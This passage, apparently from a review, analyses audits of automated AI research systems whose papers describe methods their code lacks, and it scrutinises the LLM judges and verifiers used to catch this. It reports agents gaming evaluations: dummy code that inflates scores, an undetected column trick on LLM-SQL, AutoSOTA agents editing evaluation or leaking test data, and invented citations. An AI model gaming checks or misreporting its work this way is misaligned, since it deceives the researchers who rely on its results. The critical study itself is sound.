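Language models did help produce this solver, since ScientistOne's agents write many candidates and develop the best ones further. The writing agent may have confused the search for the algorithm with the algorithm itself. A DeepScientist paper on EPLB fits this explanation. It describes an "LLM-driven evolutionary search over 27 generations", but its code is a deterministic load balancer. Meng and colleagues report that when a paper described the wrong class of algorithm, the most common error was describing a learning or search loop that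 the code lacked, though they do not propose this explanation for it.

The audit's main text attributes the phrase "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" to ScientistOne, but its appendix attributes it to an AI-Researcher paper, also on Cloudcast. Both systems may have produced it, since they ran on the same model. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), a later account of the project for general readers, uses the phrase as an example of what the baseline systems did, so its readers would not learn that ScientistOne may have made this mistake too.

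### The 95 findings

A failed paper can contain several separate discrepancies, and Meng and colleagues sorted 95 of them into three classes.

| Class | All findings | Papers affected | AutoResearchClaw | DeepScientist | AI-Researcher | ScientistOne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing, incomplete or broken component | 49 | 19 | 23 | 16 | 9 | 1 |
| Different class of algorithm | 37 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 3 | 4 |
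| "Deceptive dummy code" | 9 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 95 | 25 | 47 | 31 | 12 | 5 |

The findings cover 25 papers, one fewer than the four systems' 26 failures (12 + 10 + 3 + 1). According to a footnote, the team left out one DeepScientist paper on Cloudcast because they could not clearly classify it. They also excluded the ten failures of AI Scientist-v2 because of the problems with its code. The three classes add up to more than 25 papers because many papers have findings of more than one kind.

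AutoResearchClaw has the most findings mainly because it has the most failed papers. Its failed papers average about four findings each, the same as AI-Researcher's.

The largest class includes STAR's missing cost model. An AI-Researcher paper on Prism describes a search that starts from several different sequences, but its code makes a single deterministic pass. Another describes penalties that should send parts of the data along different routes, but its code assigns every part the same route. That component exists but, like a placeholder, has no effect.

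The second class covers substituted algorithms. One AI-Researcher paper describes iterated local search, which repeatedly disturbs a good solution and improves it again. Its code instead uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts worse solutions, but less often as the search goes on. The two methods are related, so some readers might hesitate to call them fundamentally different. An AutoResearchClaw paper on LLM-SQL is a clearer case because it reports comparing 36 ways of prompting a language model, while its code only reorders a table by fixed rules.

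The judges also applied their rule more broadly than its wording suggests. Only 15 of the 25 papers have a finding in the class for different algorithms. The other ten failed because of missing or broken components or supposedly deceptive code. Some of those ten might have passed if the judges had read "fundamentally different algorithm" literally.

The name of the third class implies intent, which can't be established from the code. Four of the nine findings in this class concern programs that read a setting called `CONDITION` or `ABLATION` at startup to choose one of several solvers. The papers describe a single algorithm and don't mention the switch, so they don't match the code. But such a switch is also an ordinary way to run several ablations from one file, and an agent could have left it in without meaning to mislead anyone.

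The other five findings concern code that raises the score without solving the task. One LLM-SQL solver, for example, returns an empty list of column positions while rearranging the values internally. The audit separately checks for violations of a task's rules, also by majority vote. Every AutoResearchClaw paper passed that check, although individual judges had flagged three of them.

### How reliable the verdicts are

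In that separate check, a few votes can change the result. Three systems independently found the same trick on LLM-SQL, moving values between columns in a way the evaluator did not detect. A majority of the five judges flagged AI-Researcher's version as a violation, but only two flagged DeepScientist's and one flagged ScientistOne's, so both of those passed. Meng and colleagues disclose this as a limitation of the judges. The method check uses the same model and also decides by majority, so it may be similarly inconsistent.

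People reviewed every failure that the other checks flagged and removed the false alarms. For the method check, they reviewed only a sample, and the published counts are the judges' uncorrected votes. The team does not report the sample size or how often the reviewers agreed with the judges. It also did not measure how many mismatches the judges missed, although it expects the true failure rate to be higher.

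The auditors also built ScientistOne, the system that ranked first. They designed it to meet the standard that the audit measures, and they had to adapt its competitors to unfamiliar tasks. They used the same model and similar limits for all five systems and published details of the adaptations, including those that went wrong. They acknowledge that the competitors' original developers might have got better results. Meng and colleagues have also published 21 ScientistOne papers with their solver code, so outsiders can check the descriptions against the code.

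*Scientist One*, an undated abstract on Google's research website, appears to describe another version of the study, with very different counts. It covers 60 papers from four systems. ScientistOne's methods match the code in 7 of 15 papers, and no other system gets above 2 of 15. The abstract doesn't explain the difference from the 14 and 12 in the larger audit. The team may have improved ScientistOne, added a better competitor or made the check more lenient, and the final figures should be read differently in each case.

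### Does the writing stage cause the mismatches?

Meng and colleagues say AutoResearchClaw scored low because its writing agent had no access to the solver's logic. By this explanation, STAR's three techniques first appeared in the manuscript, rather than being implemented and later removed from the code.

In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain that their system records every value an experiment produces and rejects a manuscript if a number in its results is missing from that record. The system also looks up every reference in scholarly databases. They describe no comparable check on the method section. The check on results should accept a number like STAR's 3,311, because a real run of the solver could have produced it.

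Liu and colleagues also used an LLM to judge whether the system's code correctly implemented the proposed method and the baselines. In fully automatic mode, the code scored an average of 0.938 out of 1 over 25 machine learning topics. This high score can be consistent with the 3 out of 15 in the later audit, because the LLM judged the experiment stage, before the manuscript existed. Code can follow the plan closely even if the paper then describes something else. The comparison is only suggestive, since Liu and colleagues used a different model, GPT-5.3-codex, and different tasks.

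The audit's appendix offers a competing explanation. AutoResearchClaw tends to plan projects with several files, but ADRS expects only one. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 solvers tried to load helper files that were missing from the submission. Meng and colleagues call this the main cause of the system's failures on both scores and methods. If a component was in a missing file, the judge could not have found it, and its description would be unverifiable rather than wrong.

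However, missing files can explain at most five of the 12 method failures. STAR is not one of those five, because its solver ran. The disconnected writing stage is a plausible explanation for the rest.

Dividing coding and writing between agents explains the other systems' results less well. DeepScientist uses a single agent for both jobs, yet ten of its 15 papers failed. AI-Researcher uses different agents, and only three of its papers failed. An agent with access to evidence may not use it. DeepScientist had tools for looking up references, but the auditors searched the logs for all 15 papers and found that it never used them. It wrote its bibliographies from memory, and about a fifth of the works it cited did not exist. It may have written its method sections from memory too, although the auditors don't report whether it reopened the code.

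### Tying each claim to a record

ScientistOne's writing agent receives the solver's code, the experiment log, the verified scores and the ablation results. It first drafts an outline that tags every factual claim with its source, such as a line in the log. A program checks that each source exists and that the main score matches the best run. A language model then looks for contradictions and exaggerated claims, and another model call rewrites the outline. This can happen twice before the system writes the paper section by section.

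A component called the Claim Verifier then checks the draft. It compares numbers with the tagged source and uses a language model to check whether the abstract of a cited work supports the claim. Meng and colleagues report that 627 of 639 numerical claims (98.1%) passed, and they count at most four of the 12 failures as real errors.

The check on methods is weaker. According to the appendix, the verifier measures how much a method claim's wording overlaps with the tagged part of the experiment log, and doesn't compare the claim with the code. Suppose ScientistOne had written the STAR paper and tagged its claim about evenly spaced anchors. If the log recorded only that the solver grouped transactions by popular keys, the overlap would be small and the verifier would flag the claim. But if an earlier line in the log read "next, try evenly spaced anchors", the claim could pass even though the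 final solver contained no such step. The false claim about LLM-guided search might have passed similarly, because a log of ScientistOne's work could well mention language models and repeated rounds of search.

The main text nevertheless credits the verifier's "method-code cross-check" with catching nearly all such errors. The team did not test this by switching the verifier off, so ScientistOne's good result could equally come from showing the writing agent the code or from drafting the outline before the prose.

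*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system, built by a team that overlaps with the one behind ScientistOne, and tests a different remedy, a repair step for the method section. A coding agent compares the finished manuscript with the code and lists the discrepancies, and a writing agent then corrects the text. The same kind of audit was applied to papers on 49 problems taken from recent conference papers. Without the repair step, 38 of the 49 papers matched their code, and with it all 49 did. Every score reproduced in both cases, so a check that only reran the code would have passed the 11 mismatched papers.

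The repair step and the audit check for nearly the same thing, so a perfect result partly shows that the system can satisfy this kind of judge. Nam and colleagues do not report that people checked the 49 verdicts. The repair also changes only the text, so it makes the description accurate but does not restore components that the coding agent dropped. The idea that motivated the project may therefore remain untested.

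ScientistTwo's Procrustes-DS, a method for detecting images that belong to none of the classes a model was trained on, is named after two techniques that its code no longer uses. Procrustes alignment rotates the features from one layer of a network to match those of another, and Dempster–Shafer theory is a way of combining evidence. Ablations showed that the alignment improved the score by only 0.01% and that the Dempster–Shafer step amounted to simple addition. ScientistTwo removed both, and the revised method section describes the new version. The audit compared that section with the code part by part and correctly found that they matched, but a reader who sees only the name would still expect both techniques.

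*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that write a short paper about each method they develop. A monitoring model compares the paper with the code and rejects the method if the two differ materially or if the paper omits a detail needed to repeat the run. The evaluator scores only methods that have passed this check, and any edit to the code requires a new one. This would have prevented the confusion in the AI Scientist-v2 runs, where the auditors received a different program from the one the paper described.

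## AutoSOTA repositories that reproduce the number but not the method

In Meng and colleagues' audit, most of DeepScientist's scores reproduced, but most of its papers did not match their code. Shen and colleagues, who had argued for combining inspection with re-execution, looked for the same pattern in a larger collection of repositories, produced by AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve other researchers' published models.

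### A system for beating published results

*AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a recent paper and its public code, gets the code running, measures a baseline score and then edits the code until the score improves. The system is named after "state of the art", the best published result on a benchmark. Its eight agents collect the data and choose the target metric, install and repair the software, watch for agents that are stuck, propose ideas, schedule the trials and enforce a set of rules. An attempt takes about five hours on average.

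Before changing the method, the agents list at least ten ideas and label each as a change to a parameter, the code or the algorithm. The system saves a snapshot before every trial so it can undo failed changes. After three parameter changes in a row, it has to try something structural. At the end, it exports the version with the best score. Its notes describe many ideas that the exported code doesn't contain, so a report based on them could easily credit the score to the wrong idea.

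The rules, called red lines, forbid the agents from editing the evaluation script, typing in predictions, training on test data, or improving the target metric by badly damaging another. Li and colleagues added them because the agents took such shortcuts more often than expected in early experiments. None of the red lines requires the written explanation of an improvement to match the code.

The project's public list, Tsinghua FIB Lab's *AutoSota* (2026), had 105 entries in May 2026. An entry normally has the improved code and a memo describing the changes, and the list's front page adds a short summary written by hand. Some improvements are tiny. The summary for one forecasting model describes a single edit, which raised a setting from 0.01 to 0.1.

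The list is sometimes inconsistent. Its main table gives a 36.60% improvement for TreeHFD, a method for explaining the predictions of decision trees, but the summary reports that the error fell from 0.0354 to 0.0345, a 2.5% reduction. The two figures must come from different runs or different measures, so anyone checking the claim would first have to find out which figure the code should reproduce.

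### The sample and the hand-checked labels

Shen and colleagues started with 188 AutoSOTA repositories but could audit only 96. They inspected the code and found at least one inconsistency in 28 of the 96 (29%). They warn that this rate describes only the repositories they could audit. The rate for the whole collection could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the other 92 have inconsistencies, to 64%, if all of them do.

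To evaluate AutoSOTA, its developers, Li and colleagues, gathered 2,347 papers with usable public code, tried 745, and kept 125 whose software they could install and whose main experiment took no more than four hours on a GPU. The system improved 105 of these, and the public list includes only successes. These filters could bias the rate in either direction. Small, working codebases are probably easier to describe correctly, but selecting attempts for higher scores also favours those that raised the score improperly.

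All 96 repositories come from AutoSOTA, so the results may not hold for other systems. Shen and colleagues say they found no other platform that releases reports with code on this scale, though FARS, which Chen and colleagues audited, seems to qualify. AutoSOTA is also unusual because it edits code that human researchers wrote. The original repository normally supplies the data loading and evaluation code, which may be why Shen and colleagues found no invented datasets.

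The reports are also shorter than papers. A report listing a few edits makes fewer claims about the method than a paper with formulas and a method section, so it has fewer chances to be wrong. Full papers about the same runs might well have contained more mismatches.

Three Claude models independently searched each repository for possible faults. Three of the researchers then checked every candidate against the code and settings, and resolved disagreements by discussion. They also looked through the repositories where the models had found nothing. The resulting labels are stronger evidence than an LLM judge's verdict alone, but the researchers were less likely to find a fault that all three models had missed.

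### How many are method-code mismatches?

Shen and colleagues sorted the faults into seven categories and a remainder. One repository can have several.

| Fault | Cases | Closest type of mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive implementation discrepancy | 10 | Different algorithm |
| Omitted implementation | 4 | Component omitted |
| False hyperparameters | 4 | Different settings |
| Dummy implementation | 1 | Placeholder |
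| Data or label leakage | 7 | None |
| Hardcoded results | 1 | None |
| Invented dataset | 0 | None |
| Other | 6 | None |

The discrepancies, omissions, false hyperparameters and the placeholder add up to 19 cases, so at most 19 of the 96 repositories (20%) have a mismatch of method or settings. At least 14 repositories (15%) have one, because the remaining 14 cases can account for at most 14 of the 28 faulty repositories. Without the hyperparameters, the upper limit falls to 15 repositories. The hardcoded result could add one to these counts if the code also lacks the evaluation that the report describes.

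The remaining faults include missing software dependencies, undocumented settings and exposed login credentials. These are problems for anyone who wants to run the code, but most do not involve a difference between the paper's method and the code's. At least one of the 28 repositories must have been included only for a fault of this kind, because the seven named categories contain just 27 cases.

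Leakage means that information from the test data or the correct answers reaches the model. Shen and colleagues found seven cases even though AutoSOTA's rules forbid training on test data. A report can describe leakage accurately even though the leakage inflates the score. One possible example is a Tsinghua FIB Lab project that combines a weak and a strong language model. The lab writes in its summary that the program picks among candidate answers using "oracle knowledge", meaning information about which answer is correct. A reader who sees this sentence can discount the listed gain of 28.42%.

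### An S-learner in place of a propensity score

Shen and colleagues describe one of the substantive discrepancies in more detail. The report credits "propensity-feature augmentation with robust ensembling" with reducing an error from 0.1829 to 0.1539. The figures match AutoSOTA's entry for CausalPFN, a model that estimates treatment effects.

Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025), in *CausalPFN*, trained a single network on many simulated datasets. Given a new table of people, with their characteristics, whether they received a treatment and how they fared, the network estimates how much the treatment would change each person's outcome. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment, so researchers measure the error on benchmarks whose outcomes are at least partly simulated. The usual measure is

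PEHE = √( (1/N) · Σ (τ(xᵢ) − τ̂(xᵢ))² ),

where N is the number of people, τ(xᵢ) is the true effect for a person with characteristics xᵢ, and τ̂(xᵢ) is the estimate. Lower is better. AutoSOTA reports the improvement, 15.9%, on a benchmark called IHDP.

The propensity score is the probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment:

e(x) = P(t = 1 | x),

where t is 1 for treated people and 0 for the rest. Propensity-feature augmentation estimates this probability and adds it to the table as an extra column. Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to older and sicker patients. A statistical model that prefers simple explanations may blame the drug for some of their poor outcomes. The extra column gives it an easy way to take into account who tends to get the drug. Aguilar, Klippert and colleagues (2026), in *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests*,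 give this reason for including the score in a related family of models, and call the problem "regularization-induced confounding".

An S-learner is a way of estimating the effect itself. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, explain that the S stands for "single", because one model μ̂ predicts the outcome from the characteristics and the treatment together. The estimated effect is the difference between two of its predictions:

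τ̂_S(x) = μ̂(x, 1) − μ̂(x, 0).

The treatment is an ordinary input here. If the model doesn't use it, the two predictions are equal and the estimated effect is zero for everyone.

According to Shen and colleagues, the evaluation code augmented the model with an S-learner and not with the propensity score. One simple way to do this would be to add the S-learner's estimate as the extra column:

```
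# described in the report
extra = chance_of_treatment(x)       # learned from x and t

# one possible S-learner version
m     = fit_outcome_model(x, t, y)   # also learns from outcomes y
extra = m(x, 1) - m(x, 0)
```

Someone who wanted to reuse the method could be misled in two ways. In a trial where a coin toss decides who gets the drug, every patient has a propensity score of 0.5. The column described in the report would be constant and useless, so a researcher with trial data would reasonably skip the method, even though the S-learner's column could still vary between patients and might help. A researcher with hospital records might adopt the method to correct for sicker patients getting the drug more often, but the experiment never tested that correction.

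The two columns also need different precautions. The propensity score is learned without the outcomes, whereas the S-learner is fitted to them. If the S-learner's column contains predictions for the same patients it was fitted to, those predictions can reflect chance patterns in the patients' outcomes, and the final model may give that column too much weight. A user who had read only the report would have no reason to guard against this.

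In Balazadeh and colleagues' own tests on IHDP, an S-learner alone had an average error of 2.57, compared with 0.58 for CausalPFN. The S-learner's estimates could still contain something useful to CausalPFN, but it is not obvious why adding a much weaker method should help. The report's explanation hides this question, which would be interesting to study.

Even a correct description would not have shown that the propensity score caused the gain. According to Tsinghua FIB Lab's summary, AutoSOTA also combined results from six resampled versions of the data and mixed predictions made at seven "temperatures", a setting that controls how spread out the model's predictions are. Such averaging often reduces errors by itself. To separate the effects, AutoSOTA would have needed to run the averaging separately with no extra column, with the propensity score, and with the S-learner.

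The starting error of 0.1829 is also much lower than the 0.58 in the original paper, which is an average over 100 versions of IHDP. AutoSOTA may have used fewer versions or a different summary, such as the median. The relative gain could still be real, but readers shouldn't compare 0.1539 with the published average.

### Eight reproduced numbers with faulty reports

Shen and colleagues also had agents rerun the experiments and examined the records of these runs by hand. The reported numbers reproduced in 33 repositories. Of these, 25 had no inconsistency in the code and eight had at least one. The rest of the table follows from the totals:

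| Code inspection | Number reproduced | Not reproduced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency | 25 | 43 | 68 |
| At least one | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 33 | 63 | 96 |

An auditor who relied on re-execution would have approved all eight faulty repositories, about a quarter of those that passed.

A reproduced number was weak evidence that a repository was sound. Of all 96 repositories, 68 (71%) had no inconsistency in the code, compared with 25 of the 33 (76%) whose number reproduced, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Failure to reproduce was an even poorer guide, since 43 of the 63 repositories that failed had no inconsistency.

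Some of the eight may have leaked data or another fault that doesn't count as a method-code mismatch, and Shen and colleagues don't break them down by type.

Many reruns failed for practical reasons, such as missing data or broken evaluation scripts. One repository reported an image quality score of 32.24, and its code matched the description. The auditors' run reached only 30.66 because a file that should have contained a trained model was a web page, and only the last stage of the program would run. Shen and colleagues call such cases blocked and distinguish them from real conflicts. Their accuracy figures, however, count a blocked run as unsupported, just like a wrong number, so some of the 63 failures do not show that a result was false.

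Auditors can also make errors by taking shortcuts in a rerun. Another report said that twelve rounds of changes had raised a detection score from 99.31 to 99.42. Codex, one of the automatic auditors in the study, ran a simplified version of the experiment to save computing time and wrongly concluded that nobody could verify the gain. ReAgent, the auditor Shen and colleagues developed, ran the full evaluation and got 99.42.

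### ReAgent's errors

ReAgent extracts the claims from a report, searches the repository for the code and settings behind each one, and runs the relevant experiments. Shen and colleagues compared its code inspection with two alternatives, Codex and Static-Audit. All three used GPT-5.4. Codex received the same report, code and task description. Static-Audit adapts the auditing framework by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, which looks for flaws such as leaked data and misused benchmarks. That framework was not designed to compare a text with its code, so the test is weak evidence of how well it does its original job.

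The study gives each auditor's accuracy over all 96 repositories and its recall over the 28 faulty ones. From these one can work out the actual numbers of errors. For ReAgent:

correct verdicts = 78.13% of 96 = 75, so 21 were wrong

faulty repositories found = 82.14% of 28 = 23, so it missed 5

sound repositories flagged = 21 − 5 = 16

The same calculation for the other two gives:

| Auditor | Faulty ones found (of 28) | Sound ones flagged (of 68) | All flagged (of 96) |
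|---|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 39 |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 66 |
| Static-Audit | 28 | 66 | 94 |

Static-Audit flagged every faulty repository, but it also flagged almost all the sound ones. Codex flagged 68% of the faulty repositories and 69% of the sound ones, so its warnings did not help distinguish them. A program that approved all 96 repositories would have been right about 68, compared with 40 for Codex and 30 for Static-Audit.

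ReAgent did much better. About 59% of its warnings were correct, and it flagged seven of the eight faulty repositories whose numbers reproduced. It is useful for deciding which repositories a person should read first, but it raised 16 false alarms, too many for its warnings to count as findings. If only five in 100 repositories were faulty, the same error rates would produce about four correct warnings and 22 false ones.

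The count of 23 may also be too high. Auditors were scored only on whether they flagged a repository as inconsistent, so flagging a faulty one counted as correct even if the auditor objected to the wrong thing. ReAgent flagged almost a quarter of the sound repositories, so some of its correct verdicts could have been lucky. Its developers also produced the labels, but they used Claude models to find candidate faults and GPT-5.4 to run ReAgent, which makes it less likely that the labels and ReAgent miss the same faults.

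Without a human check, the three auditors would have reported rates of 41% (ReAgent), 69% (Codex) and 98% (Static-Audit) for the same 96 repositories. After hand-checking, the rate was 29%, and at most 20% of the repositories had a mismatch of method or settings.

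## Missing records and confirmed mismatches in the XCIENTIST audit

When Shen and colleagues scored their auditors, they counted a blocked rerun as unsupported, just like a wrong number. Wang and colleagues' main measure is similarly a rate that combines claims nobody could check with claims known to be wrong. Their technical report, revised in September 2026, presents XCIENTIST, an AI research system that covers everything from the literature review to the write-up, and uses this rate to compare it with EvoScientist, InternAgent-1.5 and AI Scientist-v2. The report also gives the two counts separately, and they support a much weaker conclusion than the combined rate does.

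Wang and colleagues use the term "claim drift" for a claim that a system still presents as supported although its support has failed. They check three relations:

- evidence to idea: a cited source must contain what the claim attributes to it;
- idea to implementation: the design that gets the credit for a result must be the one the system built and ran;
- experiment to claim: the experiments must be enough for the conclusion drawn from them.

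Only the relation between idea and implementation concerns method-code mismatches.

### A plug-in that became a replacement

Wang and colleagues began with the records of three AI Scientist-v2 runs. The plan in one example was a plug-in, a small addition to an existing model. The code contained a separate model that took the existing one's place:

```
# planned
forecast = existing_model(x) + correction(x)

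# built
forecast = new_model(x)
```

The score therefore said nothing about the correction, and the controls that could have tested the plug-in were missing too.

XCIENTIST made the same error when it was asked to improve the traffic forecasts of an established model, Graph WaveNet, by adding corrections to its predictions. The first candidate replaced Graph WaveNet instead and had an average error of 1.723, compared with 1.588 for the original. Someone who took that score as a test of corrections could have wrongly abandoned the idea. Four later versions restored Graph WaveNet and changed only the correction. Two of them were still worse than the original, but the last had an error of 1.556, 2% lower than the original's. The final correction worked differently from the one first planned, so its success doesn't show that the first plan would have worked.

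Wang and colleagues don't count the failed candidate as drift because they record it as a replacement and don't use its score as evidence about corrections.

### One rate for two different things

For each system and task, a language model extracted the main claims and looked for evidence in the system's saved records, within a fixed budget. It then marked each claim as supported, drifted or unverifiable. The published rate is

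claim drift rate = (drifted + unverifiable) / all claims.

The tasks were a memory system for chatbots, traffic forecasting, and neural networks that solve the heat equation. The table shows the total claims about implementation for each task, in that order.

| System | Claims | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoScientist | 9 + 16 + 8 = 33 | 0 | 8 + 13 + 3 = 24 | 72.7% |
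| InternAgent-1.5 | 16 + 11 + 11 = 38 | 0 | 16 + 11 + 6 = 33 | 86.8% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 12 + 9 + 22 = 43 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 5 + 8 + 16 = 29 | 72.1% |
| These three together | 114 | 2 | 86 | 77.2% |
| XCIENTIST | 49 + 35 + 38 = 122 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 | 6.6% |

The audit confirmed a mismatch in 2 of the 114 claims (1.8%) from XCIENTIST's rivals and in 1 of XCIENTIST's 122 (0.8%). The rivals' high rates in the last column therefore mostly reflect missing evidence, not papers shown to describe something other than what the systems ran. InternAgent-1.5, for example, has a rate of 100% on both the memory and traffic tasks but no confirmed mismatches on either. On the memory task, the audit confirmed no mismatches for any system, so missing evidence accounts for the whole difference between XCIENTIST's 4.1% and InternAgent-1.5's 100%.

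The rate is a worst case that treats every unverifiable claim as false. On that assumption, 77.2% of the rivals' claims would be mismatches, compared with 6.6% of XCIENTIST's. If every unverifiable claim were true, the figures would be 1.8% and 0.8%. The ranges for XCIENTIST and its rivals overlap, so these counts cannot establish which systems describe their code more accurately.

Leaving out the undecided claims still doesn't establish that XCIENTIST has a lower failure rate than its three rivals. Among the claims that the audit could decide, 2 of 28 failed for the rivals and 1 of 115 failed for XCIENTIST. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The test also assumes that the claims are independent, but claims from the same run are not.

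Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the difference comes from unverifiable claims, and they describe XCIENTIST's advantage as auditability. That is a real advantage, since a reader can do little with a claim that nobody can check. But the metric's name is misleading, because a "claim drift rate" of 100% sounds like a finding about what the systems did.

Many claims were left undecided partly because Wang and colleagues set a strict standard of proof. Meng and colleagues passed a paper if its method section matched the solver's code. Wang and colleagues also required evidence that this code had run and produced the result. A correct implementation with no record of its execution would therefore pass the earlier check but be unverifiable in this one.

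### What a wider search found

In a second round, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra web access and had it recheck every unverifiable record across all three relations. Of the three rivals' 172 unverifiable records, it found support for 113, classified 34 as drifted and left 25 undecided. About two thirds of the records that had raised the rivals' rates were therefore sound, and the first audit had missed the evidence. Of XCIENTIST's 26 records, 22 were supported, one had drifted and three remained undecided.

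| System | Records | Confirmed drift, first audit | After the wider search | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 9 (8.1%) | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 16 (14.4%) | 9 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 23 (18.9%) | 7 |
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 4 (1.1%) | 3 |

These figures are better evidence for XCIENTIST than the original rate, because they rest on confirmed failures. But they provide little evidence about whether the code matches the described methods. Wang and colleagues report the second round by system, not by relation, and half of the rivals' 172 unverifiable records concerned implementation. Anywhere from none to all of the 34 new failures could be method-code mismatches, so the confirmed total of such mismatches is between 2 and 36 of 114 claims. The second round also didn't reopen claims already marked as supported, including 333 for XCIENTIST.

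People then reviewed 20 selected records and kept 14 of the automated labels. All six changes favoured the systems. Five unverifiable claims became supported after the reviewers recovered missing run records or scores, and one supposed failure turned out to depend on how one reads a sentence about earlier research. The reviewers could look at material outside the automated audit, so the 70% of labels they kept doesn't measure how often people and the model agree on the same evidence. The sample was not random, and the published rates don't reflect the changes.

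Seven of the 20 records concern implementation, and the reviewers changed the label on only one of them. For InternAgent-1.5, they found the records of two runs and matched the fingerprints of the source files to the code, confirming that each score came from the intended version. For EvoScientist, they could not confirm this from copies of the source code with matching fingerprints, because nothing linked those copies to the runs that produced the reported scores.

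In one AI Scientist-v2 record, the system claimed that its solution to the heat equation was exactly zero along the edges of a square, because one part had the factor x(1−x)y(1−y) and the rest was a sine function that also vanished there. The mathematics is easy to check, but the reviewers could not tell which method file the completed runs had used, because earlier and later results pointed to different files. In a separate record, they recovered and confirmed the main runs' scores, but this did not show which file had been used.

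The reviewers also upheld a confirmed failure in which AI Scientist-v2 had switched two conditions. It claimed that balancing the terms of the loss helped slightly on a one-dimensional problem and did harm on two others. The logged errors show the reverse:

| Problem | Error with balancing | Error without |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional heat | 0.852 | 0.850 |
| Two-dimensional heat | 1.199 | 1.276 |
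| PINNACLE heat | 1.001 | 1.573 |

This resembles running the baseline under the new method's name, except that the program may have been correct and its two settings swapped only in the write-up. Even with the labels corrected, the finding would have been worth little. The score is the size of the error divided by the size of the true solution, so a program that output zero everywhere would score exactly 1. On two of the three problems, neither version scored below 1.

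One of the 20 records doesn't match the published counts. The appendix lists an XCIENTIST claim about training stability on the heat equation as drifted under the relation between experiment and claim, but the main table has no drifted XCIENTIST claims under that relation. The label may come from the second round, which found one new failure by XCIENTIST.

### Code without a record of the run

Missing run records are common beyond these four systems. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed what 24 working research systems had made public. Twenty (83%) release code, but only nine (38%) release random seeds or execution traces, which are step-by-step records of what a system did. At least 11 systems therefore release code without either.

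The 38% figure overstates how many systems release enough to check for method-code mismatches, because the survey counts any system that releases either a seed or the version of the code behind a reported score. A seed helps someone repeat a run, but it doesn't identify that version. Ding and colleagues also did not test whether the published code runs. Their count of released material is still fairly dependable. A second coder, working only from abstracts, agreed with it for 90% of a sample of ten systems, compared with 50% agreement on how autonomous the systems were.

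The survey lists Jr. AI Scientist as releasing only code. Its developers knew how they had run the experiment, so they could say that the multi-scale weight had played no part in the reported score. An outsider with only the code would have found a working multi-scale function and might have concluded that the paper was accurate.

AI Scientist-v2 releases traces, yet the first XCIENTIST audit found 29 of its 43 implementation claims unverifiable. A trace has to identify the code version and settings behind each score. EvoScientist did this for one traffic forecast by keeping the command, progress log, scores and a snapshot of the code in a single folder. Both the automated audit and the human reviewers accepted the claim about this forecast.

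### Components, contracts and validators

XCIENTIST is designed to produce such records routinely. It first breaks an idea into named components and notes the role, source, risks and proposed test of each. A planner then maps every component to a part of the program, which must include a switch that turns the component off or replaces it with something simpler.

Each coding step then comes with a contract listing the inputs, the folders the coding agent may change, the outputs it must produce and a command for checking them. The agent must use real data and models, not mock versions. A separate validator inspects the changed files and the evidence that they ran, and may not rely on the coding agent's summary. If the step fails, the coding agent gets the objections and tries again, up to a limit. The last step must run the complete program on the real dataset.

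Experiments follow the same pattern. XCIENTIST compares the baseline with the full method, then has to run a separate ablation for every component on the list. If it reaches its round limit first, it records that it stopped before finishing.

Under such a contract, the tree search that disappeared from Trehan and Chopra's project should have failed at the coding stage, because no part of the rewritten script corresponded to it. ScientistOne's Claim Verifier, as Meng and Pfister describe it, starts only after a draft exists.

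The component list worked as intended in the traffic study. One component was a filter meant to remove information that Graph WaveNet had already captured. Removing the filter changed the error by only 0.0019, so XCIENTIST replaced it with a step that favours corrections containing new information. Removing the new step raised the error by 0.0042, which is some support for keeping it. But that is only about an eighth of the total improvement of 0.032, so most of the gain must come from elsewhere or depend on several components together.

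The memory study did not meet XCIENTIST's own standard. Its full system scored 0.391 on question answering, against 0.306 for an existing system called A-Mem, and used 64% less text per question. The component list has four entries, each with its own file and switch, but comparable ablations were not available for all of them. Wang and colleagues therefore claim a gain only for the whole system. The design also depends on a store of notes that cannot be altered. This store is not on the list, so ablating all four components would not have tested it.

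Wang and colleagues give identical scores for A-Mem and for XCIENTIST's own program with all four components switched off. The two programs may be the same, since the work started from A-Mem's code, but the paper doesn't show that switching everything off restores A-Mem. An implementation check should establish this before anyone describes the result as an improvement on A-Mem.

A switch can also do something other than what its name suggests, as happened in XCIENTIST's one confirmed implementation mismatch. Its heat-equation model adds fine corrections to a coarse solution. XCIENTIST claimed that the coarse part was essential, because disabling it caused a catastrophic loss of accuracy. Roughly, the difference was this:

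```
# a clean removal
answer = fine(x)

# what the ablation ran
answer = untrained_coarse(x) + fine(x)
```

The ablation skipped training the coarse part but still added its output to the answer, and it also changed how the corrections worked. Adding the output of an untrained network would spoil almost any solution, so the collapse is not evidence that the coarse part was needed. A validator that checks for one ablation per component can pass this one unless it also checks what the switch does in the code.

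Nobody has tested whether XCIENTIST's claims are checkable because of its contracts. Wang and colleagues did not run the system without them, and they did not repeat whole projects to see how much the results vary. They also audited their own system, using relations they had defined and evidence files they had assembled for all four systems. XCIENTIST saves the kind of record that they looked for in the audit, which is a merit of the design but also gives it an advantage in the comparison. Each system was also judged on its own claims, which differ. One InternAgent-1.5 claim that passed was only that an effect could not be separated from chance, and a system that writes many such cautious sentences will get a low rate.

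### Approval before the run

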